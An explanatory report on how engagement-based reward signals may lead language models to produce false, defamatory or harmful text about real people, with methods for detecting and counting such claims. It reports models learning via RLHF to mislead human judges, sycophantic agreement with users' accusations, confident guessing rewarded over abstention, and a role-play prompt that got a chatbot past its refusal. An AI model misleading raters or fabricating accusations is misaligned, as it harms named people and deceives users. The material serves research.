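# How engagement-based reward signals shape the truthfulness and harm of generated text about real people

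## What is an engagement-based reward, and what can a model get wrong about a real person?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Such models write answers for chatbots like ChatGPT, the summaries that search engines place above their results, and some advertisements and social media posts. Besides teaching the models to predict text, developers adjust them towards output that people rate highly, click on or come back to. People use the same systems to ask about other people, such as a colleague, a landlord or a candidate for office.

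An engagement-based reward is a score that a developer derives from how people respond to text (a thumbs-up, a click, another visit the next day) and uses in training to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. The reward is user approval when the response comes from the person talking to the model, and audience approval when it comes from readers of text that the model wrote for someone else, as with likes on a post. The question is whether such rewards lead models to write more false or damaging things about a named person, meaning a real, identifiable individual. Researchers who run experiments on engagement and approval seldom score claims about people, and those who study false claims about people, in tests and in court cases, seldom trace them to a reward.

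### How developers make a chatbot

The developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. From this, the model acquires grammar, general knowledge and a patchy record of whatever that writing contained about individuals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models.

The third step is reinforcement learning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

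Nobody can rate every response by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raw material is usually pairs: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The standard method, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, gives each response a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers response A to response B at

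σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance; a lead of two points means about 88%. Training moves the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The developer then tunes the language model to make this quantity as large as it can be, on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL(model, reference model).

Here x is the prompt and y the response, KL measures how far the model's output has drifted from that of an earlier version, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The expression has no separate term for truth, so truth counts only to the extent that it raises r, which depends on whether the people behind the ratings noticed it and preferred it. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a developer can replace r with an automatic check of the answer, but there is seldom a reference answer for checking a sentence about a living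 person.

The last step is deciding which version to ship. OpenAI puts its candidates through fixed sets of test questions, safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with expert staff. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

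*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account of a chatbot built for engagement from end to end. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta ran a week-long A/B test of each update, typically with 10% of traffic on each side. The team judged success mainly by breadth, the average share of the test's periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch improved on the one before, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

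### Three routes from engagement to output

Engagement can enter at every step after pre-training, and the signal does not have to come from the public. Meta's most important reward came from paid annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. The questions they answered changed over time, but always included whether the reply refused a harmless request and whether it relied on stock phrases. Neither question covers whether the reply is true. The annotators also often disagreed. A reward model of the kind described above predicted a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time on pairs where three annotators had agreed.

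*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that signals from ordinary users attract developers because they are free to collect, match the provider's commercial interest, and could help tailor a model to each user. Developers can use these signals in three ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

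The most direct way to use an engagement signal is to train on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the Meta AI chatbot, where users can give a reply a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand receives one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the reaction, then added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live test, Love reactions rose by 9.7% when the new score had a weight of 0.1, and by 28% when it had a weight of 0.3.

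A model can also be rewarded for audience approval, such as clicks on ads. Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts under the same image, title and target group, so that a gap in click-through rate (clicks divided by views) reflects the wording. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) turned these gaps into preference pairs, trained a reward model on them and used it to tune a text-writing model. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, those given the tuned model achieved click-through rates 6.7% higher than those whose model had only learned to imitate selected ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method tried on Alibaba's shopping platforms, which gives more weight to pairs with a larger and more certain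 gain in clicks.

Rejection fine-tuning is a softer form of training. The developer samples several replies to a prompt, keeps the one that scores best and trains the model to imitate it. Nie and colleagues ranked the samples partly by predictions of two user signals, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes. They advise against reinforcement learning directly on such signals, partly because users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are more common.

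The second route is selection between finished models. A developer who builds five versions and ships the one that kept people talking longest has selected for engagement, and for anything that goes with it, even if no thumbs-up ever entered training. The same reward model can be used for both training and selection. Over ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted Love score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real reactions. Han and colleagues propose using it as a release check, alongside separate checks that include factuality.

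An early published case falls between these two routes. In 2023 Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained a reward model on whether users kept chatting, whether they asked for a different reply, and how many stars they gave. It left the chatbot itself unchanged. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the reward model picked the one to show. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and about 30% more users were still active after thirty days. The work is now dated and used a small model by present standards, but it shows that selection alone can increase engagement substantially.

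Third, a developer or a user can tell a finished model to be engaging, which involves no score and does not change the model itself. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked models for an "accurate, engaging, and concise" biography. Several of the models mixed up people who share a name, but the study was not designed to test the word "engaging" and gives no evidence that it caused the errors. Instructions do affect what a model writes, and they can be changed quickly. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, it edited the standing instructions first and replaced the model afterwards.

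| Signal | Who gives it | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of two replies by how engaging they are | Paid annotators | Main training reward (Nie and colleagues) |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | User | A/B tests, and from April 2025 a training reward (OpenAI) |
| "Love" reaction | User | Training reward and release forecast (Han and colleagues) |
| Further message within ten minutes | User | Ranking of samples for training (Nie and colleagues) |
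| Request for a new reply, star rating | User | Choice between replies (Irvine and colleagues) |
| Side-by-side vote, usage patterns | User | A/B tests (OpenAI) |
| Click on an advertisement | Reader | Training reward (Jiang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) |

Research on engagement-based rewards mainly reports reactions, clicks and return visits. The main quality measures that Nie and colleagues list include length, emojis, preachiness, needless refusals, and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none counts false statements about people. Their pipeline screens user conversations for identifying details before annotators see them. If the screen works as they describe, few of the replies that shaped the reward concerned an identifiable private person. How the model treats such people would then be a by-product of what it learned from other conversations, though nobody has tested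 this.

### Five faults in text about a named person

The following cases come from the other body of work, on false claims, and none of them shows what reward, if any, influenced the output. I illustrate them all with the same fictional person, Orla Venn, the treasurer of a fictional rowing club.

A model can make up a claim about a person. For example, a chatbot asked who Orla Venn is might answer that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019, though no such trial took place. This is the plainest kind of hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The legal study *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) collects real instances. ChatGPT accused a radio host in Georgia of an imaginary embezzlement, and an American law professor of sexual harassment without apparent basis.

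A model can merge people who share a name without making up any facts. Another Orla Venn, in another country, did go to prison, and the reply attributes her prison sentence to the treasurer. Chiang and Lee show how hard this kind of error can be to notice. One model's biography of "Dick Hanley" gave him the birth year of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure. Every statement was true of somebody, but the biography as a whole described no real person. The result is much worse when one of the people has a criminal record, as when ChatGPT attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name.

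Overstatement starts from a real record of the right person. Auditors once queried two of Venn's receipts and accepted her explanation, but the chatbot reports that they caught her embezzling. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was the subject of an extreme case. He had been the whistleblower in a foreign bribery scandal, but ChatGPT reversed his role and named him as one of the guilty.

In the fourth fault, endorsement, the chatbot supports an accusation made by the user. A club member writes that Venn is obviously stealing and asks whether he should warn the others. The chatbot has no evidence beyond his word, but it replies that his suspicions are well founded and that people deserve to know. This is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and in this case it affects a third party. In related research, Williams and colleagues found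 that models trained on simulated user approval agreed more and more strongly with users' political opinions. Whether such training also makes models endorse accusations against real people needs a separate test.

The last fault is harming someone without saying anything false. When asked about Venn, the chatbot gives her correct home address and the name of the clinic that treats her, which is a harmful disclosure. Or, on request, it writes a cruel verse about her stammer, which is abuse. Fact-checking would not flag the disclosure because it is accurate, and the verse contains few claims to check.

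### False, defamatory and harmful

English law, as Binns and Edwards summarise it, treats as defamation the publication of false information that tends to damage someone's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person. A defamatory claim in this sense is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else, that harms the person by damaging their reputation. The chatbot's claim that Venn has a fraud conviction is false, harmful and defamatory, but other claims can be false or harmful without being defamatory. If the chatbot credits her with a rowing medal she never won, the statement is false and probably does no harm. If it gives a wrong address for her and angry strangers go there, the statement is false and dangerous but does not damage her reputation. If it gives her real address, the statement is harmful but true.

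Real cases can be harder to classify. Binns, who teaches at Oxford, found a clickbait website that called him a Cambridge professor and quoted a remark about robots and emotion that he could not recall making. He and Edwards assume, but do not claim to prove, that a language model wrote the text. The quotation is bland and does not discredit him, but they argue that appearing on such a site might lower his standing, so it is unclear whether even this small error is defamatory. Anyone who counts faults therefore has to decide first which of the three properties to count. A count of false statements includes the medal but not the correct address, while a count of defamatory statements includes neither.

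### Who gives the reward and who bears the harm

In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. An AI-generated Google summary had falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, according to The Canadian Press's *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that the summary had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same last name. The First Nation apologised, and MacIsaac has since sued Google (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026). None of these accounts connects the summary to an engagement-based reward, so the case should not be used as evidence of one.

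Each signal in the table above comes from an annotator, a user or a reader. MacIsaac was none of these. He learned of the summary when the people who had read it confronted him. They had taken it for fact, so they had no reason to mark it down. The error harms the named person, who could have corrected it but usually has no part in the rating.

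## Why would rewarding approval favour false or damaging claims about people?

Training on approval makes a false claim about a person more likely only if the claim scores higher than a true or cautious reply would have. This could happen for four main reasons. Raters cannot check facts about obscure people, and they tend to prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance. Negative, moralised or surprising claims attract attention, and users like a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel. Each reason holds only under certain conditions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on approval that did not score claims about people, or from studies of human readers that involved no language model.

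### Raters cannot check claims about obscure people

Many errors about people arise before any reward enters training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for facts like birthdays, a model fresh from pre-training will have an error rate roughly equal to, or above, the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, but the birthday of Orla Venn, the fictional rowing club treasurer, might appear in one or none. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed from the number of things seen in it once. The proof assumes that the model is well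 calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right.

Approval training could correct such errors if raters noticed them and minded. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of fault in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Checking a fact also takes more work than spotting a refusal, and the crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is full agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

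Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model trains on ratings like these. Their model, the small Llama 2 7B, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They tuned it with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two replies. Human judges had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Tuning raised the judges' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely made the answers more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning, the share of answers that judges accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The tuned model often supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

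Those judges had the passage to consult and earned more for correct verdicts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stranger usually has neither a source text nor a financial incentive, so errors about people may be even easier to miss. This is an inference, because the experiment tested reading comprehension and used a model that is now old. It shows that approval can rise without accuracy, but it did not measure how often this happens with claims about people.

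In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that one version of ChatGPT falsely said Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model produced this accusation because he had written academic articles on trade secrets. Such replies often contain invented quotations and newspaper articles, so they look just like true ones. A rater who did not know Lemley would have had little reason to doubt the claim, though nobody has shown that rewarding approval caused it.

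This mechanism fails when raters know the person or can easily check the claim. Members of Venn's club would immediately reject a story that she had been convicted of fraud. A paid annotator with enough time and access to court records might reject it too, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that annotators also need explicit instructions to look for factual errors.

### A confident guess can earn more than "I don't know"

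Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and on average scores higher if the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same research, shows how this affects comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost three times as many errors.

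Kalai and colleagues write about test scores, but guessing can also raise user ratings, for a different reason. Test graders have an answer key and so catch every error, but they usually don't penalise errors. Users may be furious about an error, but only if they notice it.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on noticing. A user asks why Orla Venn left her last job, and the model has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. An answer that the user accepts earns 1 point, an error that the user catches earns −1, and abstention earns 0.2, because some users appreciate honesty. If users catch a share c of the errors, the average score for guessing is

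0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × [(1 − c) × 1 + c × (−1)] = 1 − 1.4c.

If users catch 10% of errors, guessing earns 0.86, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. If they catch 90%, guessing earns −0.26, so abstaining is better. The two choices earn the same when users catch about 57% of errors. At a 10% catch rate, even a model that always guessed wrong would earn 0.8.

This sum leaves out any harm to Venn. The model could guess that she moved to another town or that her employer caught her stealing, and if users accepted both guesses equally often, both would score 0.86. For abstention to score higher than guessing at that catch rate, a developer would have to subtract about 0.94 points for each false answer. Users who do not know that she has been wronged cannot supply that penalty through their ratings.

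When the same invented scores are applied to the real SimpleQA results, the model that users appear to favour depends on how well they can check the answers. If users caught 10% of errors, o4-mini would average 0.84 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini 0.53. If they caught 90%, o4-mini would average −0.36 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 0.12.

A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues makes the low value given to abstention plausible. They instructed models to sound either authoritative or cautious. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% and produced the lowest-rated texts. Across all the texts, quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Excluding refusals, crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but a careful check by the researchers found fewer. Crowdworkers also missed more of the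 real errors in assertive texts. A confident tone can therefore raise the score of a guess and make its errors harder to notice. The experiment did not test claims about individuals.

The wording of a question can also make a model more likely to guess. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms, events, places and creative works. Six fairly small open models gave made-up information 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that assumes it exists. "What was Orla Venn convicted of?" makes the same kind of assumption, but the test left out people, so its rates may not apply to them. Rates also ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, so some models are much more prone to guessing than others, but the comparison does not show whether rewards caused the difference.

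Even when a model abstains from making claims about a person, a small change to the prompt can undo this. Henderson and colleagues found that Google's Bard chatbot declined to answer when asked what Henderson had been accused of. When they asked again but first told it to be a great private investigator, it produced detailed false allegations of academic misconduct, with invented quotations from him.

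Reinforcement learning may make it harder for a model to tell when it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues reprint a result from the development of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well after pre-training, but less well after reinforcement learning. Since OpenAI used several reward signals, the result does not show that user approval was responsible.

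The incentive to guess disappears if users catch enough errors, or if declining to answer earns enough credit to compete with guessing. One group of remedies is based on this.

### Negative and surprising claims attract attention

Audience approval adds a different pressure, because readers decide what to click on or share before they decide what to believe. Four studies of human-written posts and headlines give some idea of how strong this pressure is.

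*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, covering stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be reposted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The false stories were also more novel, and people's replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The result held when the researchers removed automated accounts. But fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, so the sample does not represent all true and false news.

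For *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other political side, such as "leftist" or "Biden" in a Republican's post, was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that people would share the post. These words predicted sharing far better than negative words in general or words that combined morality and emotion. Some of the words for the other side were politicians' names, which brings this study closer to claims about individuals than the other three, but the researchers did not check whether the posts were true. The result is also a correlation, and posts that mention opponents may differ in other ways.

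A randomised design can remove that problem. The website Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed these tests, which covered about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click-through rate by 2.3%. Sad words attracted more clicks, but angry words had no clear effect. Accusations tend to be angry, so they may not attract more clicks just because they are negative.

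The remaining study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), examined a ranking system that learns from engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person with the most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones, and 46% were hostile towards the other side, compared with 38%. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, but users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

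A preference of this kind can build up when a developer selects drafts and trains on the winners. Suppose a model writes social media posts about the accounts of Venn's club. A small share p of its drafts, 2%, are sensational, and the rest are plain. The developer uses rejection fine-tuning, keeping whichever of two drafts readers prefer. When a sensational draft meets a plain one, it wins with probability w, here 80%. The sensational share of the retained examples is then

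p² + 2p(1 − p)w.

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are sensational, and the second covers mixed pairs that the sensational draft wins. After one round, 3.2% of the retained drafts are sensational. If each new set of drafts has the same share of sensational drafts as those retained from the previous round, the retained share rises to 5.0% after two rounds and to more than half after eight. If sensational drafts contain more false claims than plain ones, false claims also increase, even if no reader prefers falsehood.

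The 80% is invented, and the result depends on it. If equal numbers of readers saw a plain headline and one with a single extra negative word, Robertson and colleagues' 2.3% would mean that about 50.6% of clicks went to the negative one. With w at 50.6%, one round would raise a 2% share only to 2.02%. But a developer who compares click rates over thousands of readers can detect small differences much more reliably than with one reader, so the more popular version wins far more often, and a slight preference in the audience can become a strong one in the training data.

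None of the four studies can show what a language model would learn. People wrote the posts, and people and platforms spread them. A model starts with its own mix of drafts and is usually trained on other rewards too, including safety. It might learn to win clicks with questions or emojis instead of accusations. The studies are also mostly about politics and news, where private individuals like Venn seldom appear. To test the link, researchers have to train a model on an audience's choices and examine what it writes, as El and Zou did with simulated audiences.

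Rewarding approval does not favour sensational drafts if they win no more than half of their contests. If they won only 30%, their share would fall from 2% to about 1.2% in one round. An increase in sensational text also would not increase false claims if the sensational drafts were as accurate as the plain ones.

### Users reward agreement with their grievances

Approval ratings in private chats may favour false claims about people even without an audience to entertain, because the user is often a party to the dispute. A club member who suspects Venn of theft may rate a reply that agrees with him above one that asks what evidence he has. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using hypothetical situations and one using live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic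 ones.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against those judgements. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or pronounced other people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs.

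In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received more thumbs-up than average. This evidence is more relevant here than most research on approval, because the harmful replies include judgments of absent people. But the category also includes conversations that harm only the user, and Sharma and colleagues did not report a separate approval rate for judgments of others. Users who like to defer to a chatbot may also rate it more generously, whatever it writes. The transcripts also can't establish whether a partner really was abusive, and calling someone "toxic" may be an opinion rather than a false statement of fact.

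More flattery does not always earn more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same OpenAI model: one with ordinary settings, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people each used one version to discuss policy or to improve emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one.

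Those results suggest that rewarding approval could discourage frank disagreement without encouraging ever more flattery. The accuracy-first version also had instructions to point out flaws in users' reasoning, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy. One writing task, a complaint about noisy upstairs neighbours, involved the relevant kind of grievance, but the neighbours were imaginary and Naveed and Fain scored the quality of the emails.

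A user who wants a second opinion before accusing someone may prefer to hear that the evidence is weak, in which case agreeing with the accusation earns no approval. The experiments on user feedback address what a model learns when users do prefer agreement.

### When approval favours the truth

Rewarding approval can also discourage false claims. In its account of the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user who recognises a false date or a mistaken identity has a reason to press it, and enough such ratings would teach a reward model to score similar errors lower. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI.

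Kalai and colleagues point to earlier research in which training on human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters are likely to recognise these because many people know they are false. Henderson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave misleading answers about accusations that nobody had made against them, while the newer GPT-4 did not. OpenAI trained both models with human feedback, so such training does not have to produce false accusations, but the comparison cannot show which change between the models helped.

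If these arguments are right, famous and obscure people face different risks. Many users can correct an error about a famous politician, but the politician's name also attracts attention and partisan hostility. An obscure person attracts less attention, but few users can recognise a false claim about them. If only two in every hundred people who asked about Venn knew enough to catch an error, guessing would earn 0.97 under the scores used above. Some of the other ninety-eight might later discover the truth, stop trusting the chatbot and return less often, but a developer would struggle to connect a missing visit with one sentence about Venn weeks earlier.

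## How are false or damaging claims about a named person detected and counted?

User ratings and return visits seldom reveal an error about someone like Orla Venn, so researchers have to look for such errors directly. They ask a model about chosen people, compare its answers with sources and count the errors. The result depends on which people they choose, how they phrase the questions and what they divide the count by. The existing tests come from research on false claims and compare finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't show the effect of a reward. Measuring that effect requires an experiment in which only the reward changes.

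### From a list of names to a list of faults

A tester first needs names at several levels of fame, because results for celebrities reveal little about how a model describes someone like a club treasurer. Wikipedia page views, or how often a name occurs in a large collection of web text, can measure fame. To check claims about people without a Wikipedia page, the tester needs another source of correct answers, such as facts that a volunteer has agreed to share. The list should also include people who share a name, since models can mix them up, and invented names, for which the right answer is "I don't know".

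The tester then puts each name into several prompts. "Who is Orla Venn?" is neutral, while "Why did the club sack Orla Venn?" assumes she was sacked. The tester also writes as a club member who accuses her and wants advice, to see whether the model endorses the accusation. Another prompt asks for a social media post about her, to test what the model writes for an audience.

The rate of unsupported claims can vary greatly with the task. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user and set them six tasks. The share of claims about the user that went beyond what the facts could support was 27% when the models suggested a birthday gift and 59% when they described the user's apartment.

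The tester also has to repeat each prompt. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give a harmless answer nine times and an accusation the tenth. If a false accusation appears in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model makes a given accusation in 1% of its replies, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once in ten replies, a 63% chance in 100 and a 95% chance in 300. A tester who finds nothing in 300 replies still can't rule out a rate just under 1%.

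Next, the tester splits each reply into single claims and checks each one. Suppose the model writes: "Orla Venn became treasurer of the rowing club in 2018. She also coaches the juniors. She left her previous job after an inquiry into missing money."

| Claim | Result of the check | Damage to reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Venn is the club's treasurer | Supported | None |
| She took the post in 2018 | Contradicted (the minutes give 2017) | None |
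| She coaches the juniors | No source either way | None |
| She left her previous job | Supported | None |
| An inquiry into missing money came first | No source either way | Severe |

The tester should count unsupported claims separately from contradicted ones, because a claim without a source may still be true. Both counts should be kept, because the most serious inventions about private people will often be unsupported rather than contradicted. If a model invents an inquiry into someone, for example, there is usually no source stating that the inquiry did not take place.

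Splitting a reply into separate claims can also hide an accusation. "Venn left her job in March" and "The firm found money missing in March" could both be true, but together they suggest that she took the money. So someone has to read the whole reply as well as the list of claims.

The last step is to grade each claim for severity and identifiability. A tester might use a severity scale that runs from a trivial slip, through something embarrassing, to an alleged crime. Identifiability is whether a reader could tell who the claim is about. "The treasurer of the village rowing club" can identify someone without naming them, while a common name with no other details may identify nobody. Two people should grade independently, without knowing which model wrote the text.

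Harmful disclosures and abuse need their own tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company's report on safety and performance tests of a chatbot that can browse and carry out tasks, scores the two separately. In conversations chosen to be difficult, ChatGPT agent followed OpenAI's rules on personal data 93.2% of the time and its rules on harassment and threats 80.3% of the time. Failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

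### Why an accuracy score misses defamation

Choosing between models by accuracy can favor one that defames a person. For example, two models might each make ten claims about Venn. The first gets four dates and places wrong and scores 60%. The second gets nine claims right but invents a fraud conviction for the tenth, and scores 90%.

A model can also lower its error rate per claim by padding a reply with true but trivial sentences, even if the reply still contains a false accusation. And a low rate per claim can still mean that many replies are damaging. If 1% of claims are false and damaging, and each reply contains 20 claims, about 18% of replies contain at least one such claim, assuming that the errors occur independently.

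The most useful single figure is the share of replies with at least one false and damaging claim about an identifiable person. Testers should also report the number of claims per reply and how often the model declines to answer, since a model that declined every question about people would score zero on the first measure.

### What the main tests measure

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularised splitting a text into small facts. A model writes a person's biography, and FActScore reports the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. The test covers only people with a Wikipedia page, and a wrong birth year counts as much as an invented conviction. It also checks facts one at a time, so it can pass a biography that merges two people with the same name. Chiang and Lee demonstrated this flaw and proposed a version that requires the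 facts to belong to one person.

Developers still test models on the FActScore biography prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports hallucination rates between 3.7% and 37.7% on these prompts for seven models without web search. On two other sets of prompts, about concepts and objects, no model exceeded 10%. Writing about people may be especially error-prone, although the sets of prompts could differ in other ways.

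PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people and publicly available facts, drawn from 18 categories according to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*. In a blog post about the system card for the models o3 and o4-mini, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the test was internal and that he could find no further details of it. Outsiders therefore can't check how famous the people are or how many of the questions concern anything damaging.

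That card, published in April (OpenAI, 2025), gives results without web search. The ChatGPT agent card, from July, adds results with web search. The last column of the table is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers, and presumably consists mostly of abstentions.

| Model | Web search | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | No | 59% | 33% | 8% |
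| o4-mini | No | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o3 | Yes | 96.6% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | 94.3% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

Without search, the newer o3 gave wrong answers twice as often as o1, partly because it answered more questions. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong. If the last column does show abstentions, o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer: it attempted 92% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, while o1 attempted 63% and got 25% of those wrong. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to explain the result, and nothing in the card connects it to an engagement-based reward.

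A low rate of wrong answers can also be misleading, because a model may simply have attempted fewer questions. In the deep research card, o3-mini answered 15% of the questions wrong and 22% right, while o1 answered 20% wrong and 55% right. Of the questions each seems to have attempted, o3-mini got about 41% wrong and o1 about 27%. The figures for o1 also differ between the two cards. OpenAI warns that its comparison values can change as it updates a model, so comparing models within one card is safer.

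Web search cut o3's error rate on PersonQA from 33% to 2.4%, but PersonQA tests publicly available facts, the kind a search is most likely to find. A search for Venn may find no page about her, or the top result may describe another woman with her name. The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac also came from a search engine.

Errors in the answer key also matter more once a model can search. OpenAI found that its deep research system, which browses the web, sometimes gave correct answers that the key marked as wrong. For example, it might list more of a well-known person's children than an out-of-date key did. The system's official rate of 13% wrong answers was therefore an overestimate.

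OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the company's current flagship on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, with identifying details removed. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the conversations come from users who noticed something wrong, so the test is likely to miss the same errors that approval ratings miss. Removing identifying details may also have removed some of the names.

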